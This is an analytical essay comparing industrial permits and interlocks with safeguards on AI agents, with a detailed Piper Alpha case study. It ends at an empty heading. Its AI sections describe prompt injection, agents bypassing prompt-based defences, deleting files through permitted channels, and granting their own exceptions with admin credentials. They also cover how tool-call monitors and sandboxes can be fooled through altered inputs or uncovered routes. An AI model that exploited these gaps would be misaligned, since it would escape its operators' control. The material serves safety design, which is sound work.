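# Procedural controls and physical interlocks as models for constraining AI agents

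## Permits, interlocks and AI agents: the ideas needed

Industrial safety practice divides safeguards into procedural and engineered controls. Procedural controls work only if a person reads a rule, understands it and follows it at the time. Engineered controls work through equipment or software and do not depend on anyone choosing to comply. For example, a crew repairing a pump can hang a "Do Not Start" notice on its power switch, but a colleague who is new to the site or in a hurry may overlook the notice and start the pump. If the crew instead turns the switch off and padlocks it in that position, the pump cannot run until somebody removes the padlock.

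American law treats locks and tags differently. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standard for servicing machines, classes a tag as a warning device without the physical restraint of a lock, and requires employers to teach their staff that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". If a switch or valve can take a lock, the employer must use one unless it can show that its tags protect people equally well. This requires a safety measure in addition to the tag, such as removing the valve's handle. The lock must be strong enough that removing it takes bolt cutters or similar force.

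Operators of AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a database or a laboratory instrument. The operator can tell the agent in writing not to delete the customer database, or can ensure that it has no means of doing so. The written instruction is plainly a notice. Other safeguards, such as a pop-up requesting human approval or a second model that screens the first, are harder to classify without looking at how they work.

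### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank safeguards in a hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), gives five levels. Elimination removes the hazard. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (Ajslev, Møller and colleagues, 2022) describes Danish building work where specialists removed lead and toxic PCBs before the ordinary builders came in. Substitution replaces the hazard with a milder one, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people, for example with a guard over a machine's moving parts. Administrative controls change how people work, and include training, job rotation and permits. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last.

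The levels are ordered by how little they depend on behaviour. NIOSH ranks three levels highest because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas the bottom two take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects only the people who wear it properly every time. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, act at the source, need little from the user, prevent the user from tampering with them and do not make the job harder. The last property is important because a control that gets in the way of the work gives people a reason to defeat it.

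In practice, safety measures tend to come from the lower levels. Ajslev and colleagues followed 12 well-regarded safety coordinators for 107 working days and counted 280 measures that the coordinators got implemented. About 54% were administrative and 35% were engineering controls; only two were eliminations. The researchers assumed that the higher levels work better and did not test this, so evidence for the ranking has to come from elsewhere.

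A safeguard's label also doesn't show how much it depends on people. Ajslev and colleagues list start-up alarms among engineering controls, yet an alarm protects people only if someone reacts to it. In its guidance *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that designers should typically assume an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, and at least one time in a hundred even with exceptional care over alarms and training.

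### How a permit to work runs

A permit to work is a written authorisation that states which hazardous job may go ahead, where, when and with what precautions. Suppose a pump carrying a flammable liquid needs a new seal. The stages below follow the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), guidance from a process-safety group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

The maintenance team first requests a permit, identifying the pump and the job. The people involved then work out the hazards, including nearby work, such as welding, that could interfere, and agree on precautions. The next step is isolation, which physically separates the pump from energy and hazardous material. The IChemE Safety Centre grades isolation by how well the crew can confirm it. Positive isolation separates the equipment completely, by removing a length of pipe or inserting a solid plate. Proved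 isolation relies on closed valves but has a vent that lets the crew check that the valves hold. Non-proved isolation also relies on closed valves, but the crew cannot check them before opening the pipe. Padlocks can secure the isolations, with their keys kept in a lockable box.

A competent person reviews all this and issues the permit, and the person in charge of the work signs to accept it. *Work Permit Systems* (2019), from the Asia Industrial Gases Association (AIGA), requires the issuer and the receiver to visit the job site together before they sign. *Permits To Work in Isolation*, from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator (HSENI), adds that nobody should issue a permit to themselves.

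A permit for a high-risk job may last 12 hours at most, or until the end of the shift. If the seal is still off when it expires, the issuer suspends the permit, and no work may take place until somebody revalidates it. Suspension is awkward because the pump is left half dismantled while people arrive who did not see it taken apart. The Piper Alpha oil platform was in that state on the night it was destroyed in 1988. When the job is finished, the receiver certifies that the pump is safe to hand back, production staff take back control, and the issuer cancels the permit.

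A permit is a procedural control that may call for an engineered one, but the paperwork cannot itself hold a valve shut. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* says that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists ways the system can let a hazard through, including the wrong type of permit, a crew that never isolates the plant as the permit requires, and plant that returns to production in an unsafe condition. A plate bolted into the pipe still works if somebody loses the permit, whereas a closed valve with a tag on it depends on the next person reading the tag.

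### How an interlock works

An interlock prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. *Interlocking isolation valves* (Brazier, 2017) gives the everyday example of a machine that will not run with its guard open. HSE distinguishes interlocks, which block commands that could cause a problem, from trips, which shut the plant down once a measurement crosses a limit.

Both use the same parts. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides such systems into sensors, logic and final elements, which are the valves, motors or relays that act on the plant. In one of its examples, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and the logic compares the reading with a limit set above the ordinary alarm level. When the pressure passes that limit, the logic switches off the signal to a small control valve, and a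 large shutdown valve closes. The system shuts down by switching a signal off so that a cut wire or a power failure has the same effect, which engineers call fail-safe design. An interlock on a pump could work in the same way. When a switch senses that the drain valve is open, the logic withholds the start signal and a relay keeps the motor off.

An interlock resets itself, so the pump can start once the drain valve closes. But HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is good justification. A manual reset gives someone a chance to ask why the plant shut down.

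An override is any way of suspending the safeguard, authorised or not. Technicians need overrides for faults and unusual jobs, and HSE expects plants to control who authorises them, and to record and review them. AIGA lists overriding a protective system among the kinds of work that require a permit. So an engineered control usually comes with a procedural one that applies when somebody wants to switch it off.

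Brazier writes that "all interlocks can be defeated", and the people in his examples are mostly trying to get a job done. Trapped-key interlocks force operators to turn valves in order, because moving the first valve frees the key to the second. They work well for the task the designer had in mind, but sites keep a master key for any other task. At a Formosa Plastics plant in 2004, an operator went to the wrong reactor, found that its drain valve would not open and concluded that the sequence control was faulty. The operator then forced the valve open with an air hose, which was within reach because staff needed it for emergency transfers. The resulting explosion killed five workers.

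Interlocks can also fail without anyone noticing. A valve that has stood open for years may have stuck, and nobody will know until a test or an emergency. Suppose these hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and technicians test the valve at intervals of τ. The average chance that the valve has already failed when needed is then about λτ/2, as long as that number is small. With one fault every 20 years on average and a test every year, the valve fails about one time in 40. With a test every four years, it fails about one time in ten, which is no better than HSE's typical operator. Lundteigen adds that a safety system and its backup are independent only if each has its own sensors, logic and final elements, since one broken controller could otherwise disable both.

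### From model output to effect

A language model produces text, which cannot delete files or open valves by itself. An agent connects the model to other software in a loop. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes agents that write control code for industrial plant, compile it, check its behaviour and revise it based on the results. If a company instead asks an agent to free up space on a server, a safeguard could be placed at each step of the task.

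1. The surrounding software assembles the model's input: standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents or earlier results. A written rule such as "never delete backups" sits here. Hostile text can arrive here too, in a document or a web page, and cause the agent to follow instructions its user did not intend, which is called prompt injection.
2. The model proposes a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs, for instance a delete command and a folder. Nothing has changed on the server yet. The model's training may make it less likely to propose some calls.
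3. The surrounding software decides whether to run the call. It can show a person an approval prompt, pass the call to a classifier (a model that judges whether it is acceptable, with some rate of error) or compare it with fixed rules.
4. The software runs the call in some environment. A sandbox, which the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, can limit the files and network addresses within reach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers users of its coding agent a range from a light sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine.
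5. The call reaches the target system with a credential, meaning a password, key or token, and gets whatever powers that system attaches to it. The company can issue a credential that reads files and cannot delete them.
6. The target system makes the change or refuses it. A database can keep deleted records for a week. A machine can have interlocks of its own.
7. The result returns to the model as text, and the loop starts again. Logs, backups and checks on the finished work belong here, after the event.

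Red Hat, the business software company, has demonstrated most of this path with a Claude model. Anthropic holds the model's requests to run commands or edit files until a worker program collects them. The worker runs them inside a sandbox, sends back the results and destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The worker receives a key for that one environment and never the customer's general key.

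Developers place safeguards at different steps along the path. Of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 14 checked whether agents had completed their tasks correctly, nine restricted the data and tools an agent could use, and three set time or budget limits. Security researchers have concentrated on step 3, where the dominant defence, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), is a deterministic policy outside the model. In *Agenra* (2026), for example, the application installs rules, the agent proposes calls, and a program called a reference monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor is meant to block a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it. Among software safeguards, this is the most similar to a physical interlock. The proposed call takes the place of the sensor reading, and the refusal to run it takes the place of the relay.

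How late a safeguard can act depends on when the agent's action becomes irreversible. *Kairos* (2026) proposes holding an agent's changes to files in a staging area, where a monitor can still discard them. An action that affects an outside party, such as sending an email, is irreversible once taken.

### Five questions to put to any safeguard

If everyone forgets the rule, the padlock on the pump still stops the action, but the tag does not. For an AI agent, "everyone" includes the model, which may misread an instruction or meet later text that contradicts it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) studied file-management agents and found that defences written into the prompt worked for only some models and that attackers could get round them. This is partly because a model reading its stored memory cannot tell from the text alone whether a claim of authority in it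 is genuine.

*Can the agent alter the mechanism or its inputs?* *Agenra* takes it as a condition that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which calls leave it. Altered inputs are a subtler problem because the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still approve the wrong action. For example, a monitor that looks up email recipients in the company directory will approve a wrong address if an attacker has changed the directory. A pressure trip with a blocked sensor line fails in much the same way.

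Controls differ in who can grant an exception and how fast. Two people must walk to the pump before one of them signs a permit, while answering an approval prompt takes a keystroke. An agent that holds an administrator's credential may be able to grant its own exceptions, which HSENI's rule against issuing a permit to oneself is meant to prevent. A slower process is not always safer, however, as Brazier's operators resorted to master keys when the interlocks left them no workable way to finish a job.

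*Does it cover every route to the harm?* The interlock at Formosa did not cover the air hose. To avoid such gaps, *Kairos* requires a monitor that sees every event on every channel, in both directions. Harm may still come by a permitted route. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external monitor allowed no deletion outside the authorised scope in 1,350 trials, but files inside that scope were lost in 31 of 42 other trials, which tested misuse of a legitimate channel. The monitor had no rule against those deletions, and as *Agenra* notes, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks. Different monitors can partly cover each other's gaps. *ConfGuard*, which protects agents that plan machine maintenance, rejects values that do not fit a physical model of the machine, so it catches calls that would pass a check on where the values came from.

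*How is it tested?* OSHA requires workers to verify an isolation before they start, and requires someone other than the people using the procedure to inspect it at least once a year. HSE wants tests that run from sensor to actuator, under the conditions of a real trip where possible. Software, unlike a valve, can also be checked by mathematical proof, and the core of *Agenra*'s monitor carries proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. These proofs cover how the program applies its rules, but not whether the rules were right or the directory was accurate. The 1,350 clean trials should be read with similar care, since the checks are deterministic and the paper treats the figure as a test of correctness, not an estimate of robustness.

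### "Physical" and "hard"

Strictly speaking, only hardware is physical, such as a padlock, a plate in a pipe or a disconnected cable. A sandbox is not physical, however well it works. OSHA's standard for isolating devices is narrower still. It excludes push buttons and selector switches, even though they are hardware, because they act on the control circuit and leave the power connected. A safeguard that uses software can still be an engineered one, since many industrial interlocks run on programmable controllers.

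A hard constraint is a limit enforced by a mechanism that neither the agent nor its supervisor can switch off during the task. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the company's sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls as a way "to set a hard boundary" on what an agent can reach. It argues convincingly that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether through a user, an attacker or the model. In the terms of the hierarchy, this comes close to elimination. However, it protects only what stays outside the sandbox, and the agent cannot use what is kept outside. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's chat site, Anthropic confines it to a temporary container on its own servers, which limits possible damage but also leaves Claude without access to the user's files.

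A single setting can therefore determine whether a software limit is a hard constraint. If a supervisor can click a button during a task to let one command run outside the sandbox, the sandbox is still an engineered control but not a hard constraint.

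## Piper Alpha, 1988: a permit system without a locked valve

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Occidental Petroleum began producing oil there in 1976 and added equipment for exporting gas two years later. On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking hydrocarbons exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 on board and two crew members of a rescue boat, 167 men in all.

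The British government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He concluded that the first leak most likely came from pipework around a pump that the night shift was trying to bring back into service. The day shift had removed a safety valve from that pipework, and the night shift did not know.

The account of the explosion is a reconstruction, because most of the physical evidence sank. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, an account for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, note that no senior member of the platform's management survived. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, adds that nobody who saw the explosion at its source survived. Sylvester-Evans worked for the consultancy that investigated possible causes on the Crown's behalf, so that account stays close to the evidence the inquiry heard.

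### The sequence on 6 July

Gas from the wells carried heavier components, mostly propane, which condensed into a liquid called condensate. Two pumps, A and B, pushed the condensate into the oil pipeline to shore, with one running and the other on standby. Each had a pressure relief valve, which opens to let fluid escape if the pressure gets too high.

Relief valves need periodic testing. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, told a workshop that the platform typically shut down for three to six weeks in summer for this work. In Rae's account, published in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), Occidental did not stop production in 1988 because demand for oil was too high. The valve tests therefore went ahead while the platform was operating.

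On the morning of 6 July the day shift took out a permit for maintenance on pump A. The pump's drive coupling was vibrating badly, and a routine two-year overhaul was due. Pump A's relief valve was the last on the platform still to be tested, and a contractor could remove it while the pump was idle. That job had a separate permit. Early in the afternoon the contractor's fitters removed the valve and almost certainly bolted a blind flange (a solid plate) over the open pipework, but nobody tested the flange for leaks.

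The valve passed its test, but the shift ended before anyone could refit it. No crane was available to lift it, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, a retelling that quotes the Cullen report. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room around the evening shift change, without telling the operations staff the job's status.

At about 21:45 pump B tripped, and the operators could not restart it. Condensate was still accumulating, and without a working pump they might have had to shut down the whole platform. A production supervisor collected the maintenance permit for pump A from the control room and signed it off so that the pump could return to service. The maintenance supervisor also signed it. A minute or two before the explosion, a gas alarm sounded in Module C, the gas compression area one floor above the pumps, and an operator climbed up to investigate.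 Several more alarms followed within seconds. Module C exploded at about 22:00.

According to Macleod and Richardson, the inquiry thought that as little as 30 kg of condensate might have escaped over thirty seconds through a flange that was not fully tightened. Sylvester-Evans, writing before the inquiry reported, gives a minimum of 45 kg for the cloud that exploded.

The investigators also considered other causes, including a scenario in which ice-like solids called hydrates blocked the pipework around pump B and the pump's relief valve failed while the operators were trying to restart it. The Crown considered this technically feasible but thought the survivors' evidence was against it. The Scottish courts later found that the cause was at pump A. CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, a law firm's note on the litigation, reports their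 finding that a contractor's employee had failed to secure the flange and an employee of the operator had let hydrocarbons into the pipework.

Pump A's motor may never have run, although some retellings suggest it did. Human Factors 101 says the crew started it at 21:55, whereas Sylvester-Evans says only that they had begun bringing it back into service. The difference matters because, if opening the pump's valves was enough to send condensate to the loose flange, a padlock on the motor's power switch would not have prevented the leak.

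### What the night shift could know

The operators knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance. They also believed, correctly according to Macleod and Richardson, that nobody had started work on the pump itself. Its fault was not especially serious, so it was reasonable to consider running it. They did not know that another team had removed its relief valve.

A separate permit recorded the work on pump A's relief valve, but someone would have had to know that permit existed to look for it. The control room kept active permits in pigeonholes sorted by area. The pumps stood on the 68-foot level and the relief valve was above them in Module C, so the permits for the pump and the valve would normally have gone into different pigeonholes. Suspended permits went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade or contractor, so a person looking there for work on pump A would have had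 to guess who might have been doing it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), which condenses the Cullen report, adds that neither permit referred to the other.

Someone looking at the pump would not have seen that its relief valve was missing, because the valve's normal position was about 8 metres higher and 15 metres away. It was placed there so that fluid passing through it could drain down into a vessel. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), an insurance industry body, observes that only a check in the field would have revealed that the valve was missing. That check would have had to include the floor above the pump.

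At the change of shift, the outgoing staff discussed the pump but did not mention the valve, and nobody had entered the valve job in the control room or maintenance logs. This closely fits a theory of disasters cited in Tombs (1990), that accidents arise when the people able to act on information do not receive it in time and in a form they can use. An AI agent has the same weakness if it is instructed to check for other jobs before changing a server but the list it reads is incomplete.

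Several retellings say the valve's permit carried an explicit warning. According to Human Factors 101, it stated that pump A must not be activated, and according to SHP, a safety trade publication, it indicated that the pump should not be restarted. In Rae's version, the permit required the pump to stay isolated and locked off, but somebody put the permit in the wrong tray. Neither Sylvester-Evans nor the Center for Chemical Process Safety mentions such a warning. In their accounts, there were two permits for two jobs, and the valve's permit could have gone where suspended permits usually went.

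The evidence does not show that better filing would have solved the problem. Staff could have filed a permit for work on a relief valve correctly and still left the night shift unaware that the work affected pump A. Better filing would have been enough if the crew had lost a clear order not to start the pump, as in the popular version of the accident.

### How the permit system worked in practice

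Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not comply with it, that they lacked adequate training, and that nobody monitored it.

The written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet at the end of a shift, inspect the work site and sign off the permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that time, so maintenance staff got into the habit of signing alone and leaving the permit in the control room or the safety office. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. Rae remembers going to the control room for a signature on an electrical isolation permit, finding nobody there and waiting for an operator to come back. The procedure also did not require staff to cross-reference permits when one job could affect another.

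The Center for Chemical Process Safety quotes the verdict that staff "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. In a speech marking the disaster's thirtieth anniversary, Cullen recalled describing the permit system as "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". Yet the supervisors on the night did use it. They found the pump's permit and both signed it off before the pump was due to return to service. They lacked a fact that was recorded in a separate document, and the habits that might have revealed it had lapsed long before.

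Training consisted largely of watching other people do the job. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that Cullen faulted Occidental for not training its staff well enough to make the permit system effective.

The lead safety operator was responsible for monitoring the permit system and reported no problems. Managers did not check independently. Because they heard no bad news, they "knew that things were going all right", in their own words. They had reason to doubt this, since a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier that year. Government inspectors had also visited the platform several times, but the inquiry found their inspections too superficial to be much use.

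The clearest warning had come on 7 September 1987, when an accident on Piper Alpha killed a contract rigger. The night shift had improvised part of a lifting job without taking out the additional permit this required, and the day shift had not passed on enough information. Both weaknesses contributed to the disaster the following July. Occidental held an internal inquiry, but its report did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance leads. The company pleaded guilty in the resulting court case and took some actions, but according to Cullen these had no lasting effect on practice.

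### The missing isolation

To bring pump A back into service, workers had to restore electrical power to the motor and reconnect the air supply to the valves on the pump's inlet and outlet. They could then open the valves with toggle buttons on a panel beside the pump. Sylvester-Evans reports the Crown's conclusion that the day shift had probably isolated the pump electrically and mechanically but had not "spaded" it (put a solid plate in the pipe). Macleod and Richardson say that the platform had no practice of locking isolation valves, inserting spades or using double block and bleed, an arrangement of two closed valves with an open vent between them.

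Some of these measures would have been more useful than others that night. Double block and bleed protects people from a leaking valve by letting any condensate that gets past the first valve escape through the vent to a safe place before it reaches the second. But the night shift was deliberately returning the pump to service, and a crew that believes a pump is ready can close the vent and open both valves.

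A spade would have been much harder to bypass. Removing one means unbolting the pipe, pulling out the plate and resealing the joint. The operators had about fifteen minutes between the failure of pump B and the explosion, which was enough time to get two signatures but probably not to remove a spade. The delay would also have given someone a chance to ask why the plate was there.

Padlocks on the inlet and outlet valves could have stopped the restart too, depending on who held the keys. If the day shift had fitted only one set of locks, for the maintenance on pump A, the supervisors would have been entitled to remove them after signing off that permit, and the condensate would still have reached the flange. The relief valve job needed its own lock, with a key that nobody could get until someone closed that job's permit. An operator at the panel would then have found a padlock still on the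 valve and had to find out whose it was, without anyone needing to search the safety office.

The day shift may not have considered the two jobs together when isolating the pump. The inquiry spent a lot of time establishing whether they had shut the pump down for the coupling repair or the two-year overhaul, because some staff would have isolated it differently for each. Both were separate from the job that left a hole in the pipework.

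Piper Alpha had one engineered barrier at the point of the leak, the blind flange, but its reliability depended on how well the fitters had installed it. Human Factors 101 suggests that they had only hand-tightened the bolts because they expected to put the valve back during the same shift. The Crown also raised the theoretical possibility that condensate vapour had ignited inside the relief line and dislodged a properly fitted flange. A locked inlet valve would have helped in either case by keeping condensate out of the line. It would not have helped if the leak had come from pump B, so the case for the lock depends on the inquiry's finding about the cause.

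### The fire pumps on manual

Piper Alpha's diesel fire pumps could start automatically and supply seawater to sprinklers across the platform. On the night of the disaster they were set to manual start, so none of the platform's own water reached the fires.

Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers. Anyone within about 5 metres of an intake could be drawn towards it when the pumps started, and a few years earlier a diver had been sucked into a pipe and survived. Staff on Piper Alpha did this whenever divers were in the water, and diving was so regular that the pumps spent most of their time on manual. Other rigs kept in close contact with their divers and switched the pumps to manual only while someone was working near an intake, which was relatively rare. Piper Alpha's practice went beyond Occidental's own policy, and a fire protection audit in 1983 had recommended ending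 it.

In manual mode, someone had to start each pump from a switch next to it. After the explosion, crew members tried several times to reach the pumps, but smoke and fire kept them back. The people who relied on a manual start had in effect assumed that a fire would not block the way to the switches.

The night shift could start pump A because no engineered control, such as a locked valve, stopped them. The fire pumps did have an engineered control, but a procedure disabled it to keep divers from being caught in the intakes. That hazard was real, and easier to imagine than a fire across the whole platform. But the procedure left everyone on board without automatic protection, even when the divers were nowhere near an intake. A shorter override would have protected the divers almost as well.

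It is unclear how much the pumps would have achieved. Tests in May 1988 showed that about half the sprinkler heads in Module C were blocked, a problem Occidental had known about since 1984 and was slow to fix. The first explosion may also have broken the water main. Macleod and Richardson think that water could not have put out the oil fires but might have cooled the structure and the gas pipelines enough to delay the worst of what followed.

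### From a small leak to 167 deaths

A 30 kg leak cannot by itself account for the loss of an entire platform. Many causes of the deaths had little to do with permits, and a lock on pump A would not have removed them.

The layout partly explains what happened. Occidental had built Piper Alpha for oil and later placed the gas equipment beside the control room and below the accommodation. The firewalls between the modules could resist a fire for four and a half to six hours, but they had no explosion rating. The first blast knocked them down, wrecked the control room, cut the power and communications, and broke oil pipes in the next module.

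The oil fire then grew because the neighbouring Tartan and Claymore platforms were still pumping into a shared pipeline. An emergency valve at Piper Alpha's end seems not to have closed tightly, so their oil could flow backwards into the fire. Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, although nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time.

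Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the contents of those gas pipelines. Three of them connected to the platform through vertical sections called risers, and by Sylvester-Evans's figures they held about 2,000 tonnes of gas, more than 60,000 times the estimated size of the first leak. The riser from Tartan burst at about 22:20 and initially released around 3 tonnes a second, compared with an average of about 1 kg a second from the first leak. The other two gas lines failed over the following hour or so.

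Lloyd's Market Association says the gas risers had no shut-off valves, but Sylvester-Evans describes an emergency valve on each pipeline. These valves were on the platform. If fire broke a riser between its valve and the seabed, closing the valve could not stop gas escaping from the pipeline. Piper Alpha had no seabed valves, which could have stopped it.

Consultants warned Occidental's managers in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and an internal report in 1988 estimated that the structure could fail within 10 to 15 minutes. According to Cullen, the managers rejected seabed valves and fireproofing as impractical. They relied on the emergency valves and a limited sprinkler system, and the first explosion disabled both.

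Most of the victims died after that explosion, 109 of them from smoke. Many had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, in line with the emergency plan, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute and nobody ordered them to leave. At least 81 men were in the block when it slid into the sea. In Rae's view, the survivors lived because they stopped following procedure and found their own way down to the water.

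Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (1993) traces most of the errors to the company's organisation, procedures and culture. Cullen came to a similar view. He said he had expected an inquiry about hardware but found that "the management of safety" was involved in everything (quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*).

A lock might have prevented the leak that led to the disaster, but the platform would have remained badly exposed to the next one, which is a good reason not to blame the disaster on a missing padlock alone. In the previous two days, crews had repaired two small leaks, one at a pressure switch on pump B and the other at a pump for another chemical.

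Engineered controls remain just as important despite this objection, because many of the management failures were decisions to do without them or to leave them in poor condition, as with the seabed valves, the fireproofing and the blocked sprinklers. Several engineered controls also failed on the night because they were designed for a different hazard, did not close properly or were within reach of the explosion. A company that relies on equipment instead of procedures still needs procedures for choosing, placing and maintaining that equipment.

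### What Cullen recommended

The energy secretary presented Cullen's report to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The report made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted all of them. The most far-reaching was for a safety case, in which the operator of every installation in British waters would have to show the regulator that it had identified its major hazards, reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and provided a temporary refuge and a means of evacuation. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted production, to HSE.

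Cullen wanted companies to harmonise their permit systems, which would matter to contractors who moved between platforms. He considered it neither necessary nor practicable to standardise the systems across the industry, according to a summary of recommendation 34 in a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Offshore installations*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the Department of Energy's safety director asked the operators' association to set up a joint working party with the drilling contractors to work on harmonisation. Cullen also wanted audits of critical procedures to examine what people actually did, since the written rules on Piper Alpha had been a poor guide to daily practice.

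Cullen was cautious about requiring hardware as well. Recommendation 44 required operators to show in their safety cases that they had adequate protection against hazards from pipelines and risers, but it let them choose the method and did not immediately require seabed valves. *Subsea pipeline isolation systems*, a conference paper from British Gas, notes that Cullen also called for studies on making the valves cheaper and more reliable, so that companies could reasonably install them more often.

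## What surveys and trials show about permits and engineered controls

Cullen found that staff on Piper Alpha routinely bypassed the permit system and that managers did not check it. Occidental may simply have run its permits worse than other companies did. HSE had begun collecting evidence on other companies' permits before the platform exploded. Its 1987 report *Dangerous Maintenance* examined accidents in the British chemical industry. According to Scott's *Management of Safety* (1992), the report found that maintenance was involved in 30% of all reported accidents, and that failures to set up or operate an adequate permit system accounted for more than 20% of the cases HSE investigated.

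Riley and Weyman (1995), in *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms*, treat the second figure as a share of the first. On that reading, permit failures, including the lack of any permit system, contributed to about 6% of reported accidents of all kinds. The percentage therefore combines accidents at plants without permits, which are a reason to introduce them, with accidents at plants that neglected their permit system, which are a reason to doubt that permits are enough.

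Maintenance is dangerous partly because it removes engineered controls. Scott explains that in normal running, guards keep people away from moving parts, and pipes and vessels keep the chemicals in. Fitters have to take the guard off or open the pipe, so they rely on a permit just when the stronger protection is gone. Maintenance accounted for 19% to 25% of reported workplace deaths each year from 1978 to 1982, according to the UK Parliament's *accident statistics*. Comparing the number of accidents under permits with the number behind guards would therefore be biased against permits, because they cover the riskier jobs.

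### Permit systems on ordinary sites

HSE also looked at plants whether or not they had had an accident. Scott reports a 1989 survey of small and medium-sized chemical plants, in which two-thirds of companies did not monitor their permit system in practice, two-thirds did not identify hazards adequately, and nearly half dealt poorly with isolation. Inspectors then visited 137 factories between April 1991 and March 1992 and found that over 60% were not auditing their permits effectively. The visits began less than five months after Cullen's report, so many companies had had little time to act on it.

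Riley and Weyman, who worked at HSE's laboratory, studied how permits worked from day to day at 19 chemical companies with fewer than 250 staff. They recorded 50 confidential interviews with fitters who worked under permits, supervisors who issued them and managers who ran the system. They also collected example permits from each site.

Nearly all the forms had a space for the job, the plant and the precautions, but only 20% (about four of the 19 companies) had a step for identifying hazards. At the other companies, the person issuing the permit identified hazards in their head, so the result depended on how many "what if?" questions they thought to ask. Entries could also be too vague to limit the work. Some permits gave the job only as "maintenance work", and a typical location was one side of a building. About 70% of responses indicated that the permit did not deal with overlapping jobs,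 the same gap that kept Piper Alpha's night shift from learning about the relief valve. HSE now advises sites to link related permits and display them where staff can check which equipment is out of service.

In the interviews, 53% of fitters also said they would check with their supervisor if the job turned out to differ from the permit, but 35% said they would probably carry on and do what was needed. Few supervisors or managers expected fitters to carry on. The percentages fit a group of 17 fitters, which would make the 35% six people. Even if those 17 had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere between about 17% and 59%. The fitters were also predicting their own behavior, which nobody observed. The finding is good evidence that supervisors and fitters understood the permit differently, but it doesn't reliably show how often fitters depart from one.

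Of the 50 people interviewed, 17 (34%) had received no training on permits, although 92% thought it important. Most companies expected workers to learn the system through experience. The lack of training may explain some of the disagreement about what a fitter should do when the work changes. The fitters who suggested improvements mainly wanted to understand the hazards better, including what might happen if something went wrong.

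Seventeen of the companies had a hand-back procedure on their permits, but staff often skipped it. Some fitters went home with the permit still in their pocket. When that happens, the control room cannot tell from its records whether the equipment is ready to run. One company had tackled this by linking permits to its system for recording working time. Riley and Weyman suggested requiring the returned permit before the plant could restart, so that production staff would have to go and find it.

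#### Permits for changing light bulbs

Five of the 19 companies required a permit for every job, including changing light bulbs and office work. This spared them from deciding which jobs were dangerous. Riley and Weyman argued that this practice discredits the permit system because people come to see permits as an obstruction. Scott argues that a supervisor who issues permits for everything has less time to think about the few jobs that could kill someone, and that those jobs no longer stand out. Neither argument comes with a measurement, such as a comparison of error rates at sites with many permits and sites with few. Most supervisors and managers interviewed did not want a permit for every job, though the fitters were more divided.

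Familiar jobs pose a similar problem, because a fitter who has done the same repair many times is unlikely to study the permit closely and may miss what is different this time. Riley and Weyman proposed controlling such work through a standard written procedure and reserving permits for jobs that need fresh thought. An operator who makes an AI agent ask permission for every harmless command faces the same choice between standing rules and case-by-case approval.

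Delay was the most common complaint, raised by 40% of respondents. The people who could authorise permits were often hard to find, and the paperwork was sometimes completed after the job had started. Riley and Weyman found little sign of managers pressing anyone to work without a permit, though, and staff generally accepted the wait. Appointing more authorisers would shorten the wait, but more people would need to know the current state of the plant. Some companies avoided the morning rush by having the night shift prepare the next day's permits.

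A signature is supposed to make someone check, but people also used the forms to protect themselves from blame. Fitters were reluctant to sign for an isolation in case someone held them responsible later. Supervisors sometimes specified more protective equipment than the job needed, partly for the same reason. According to Scott, overspecifying devalues the occasions when full protection is necessary.

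#### Two decades later

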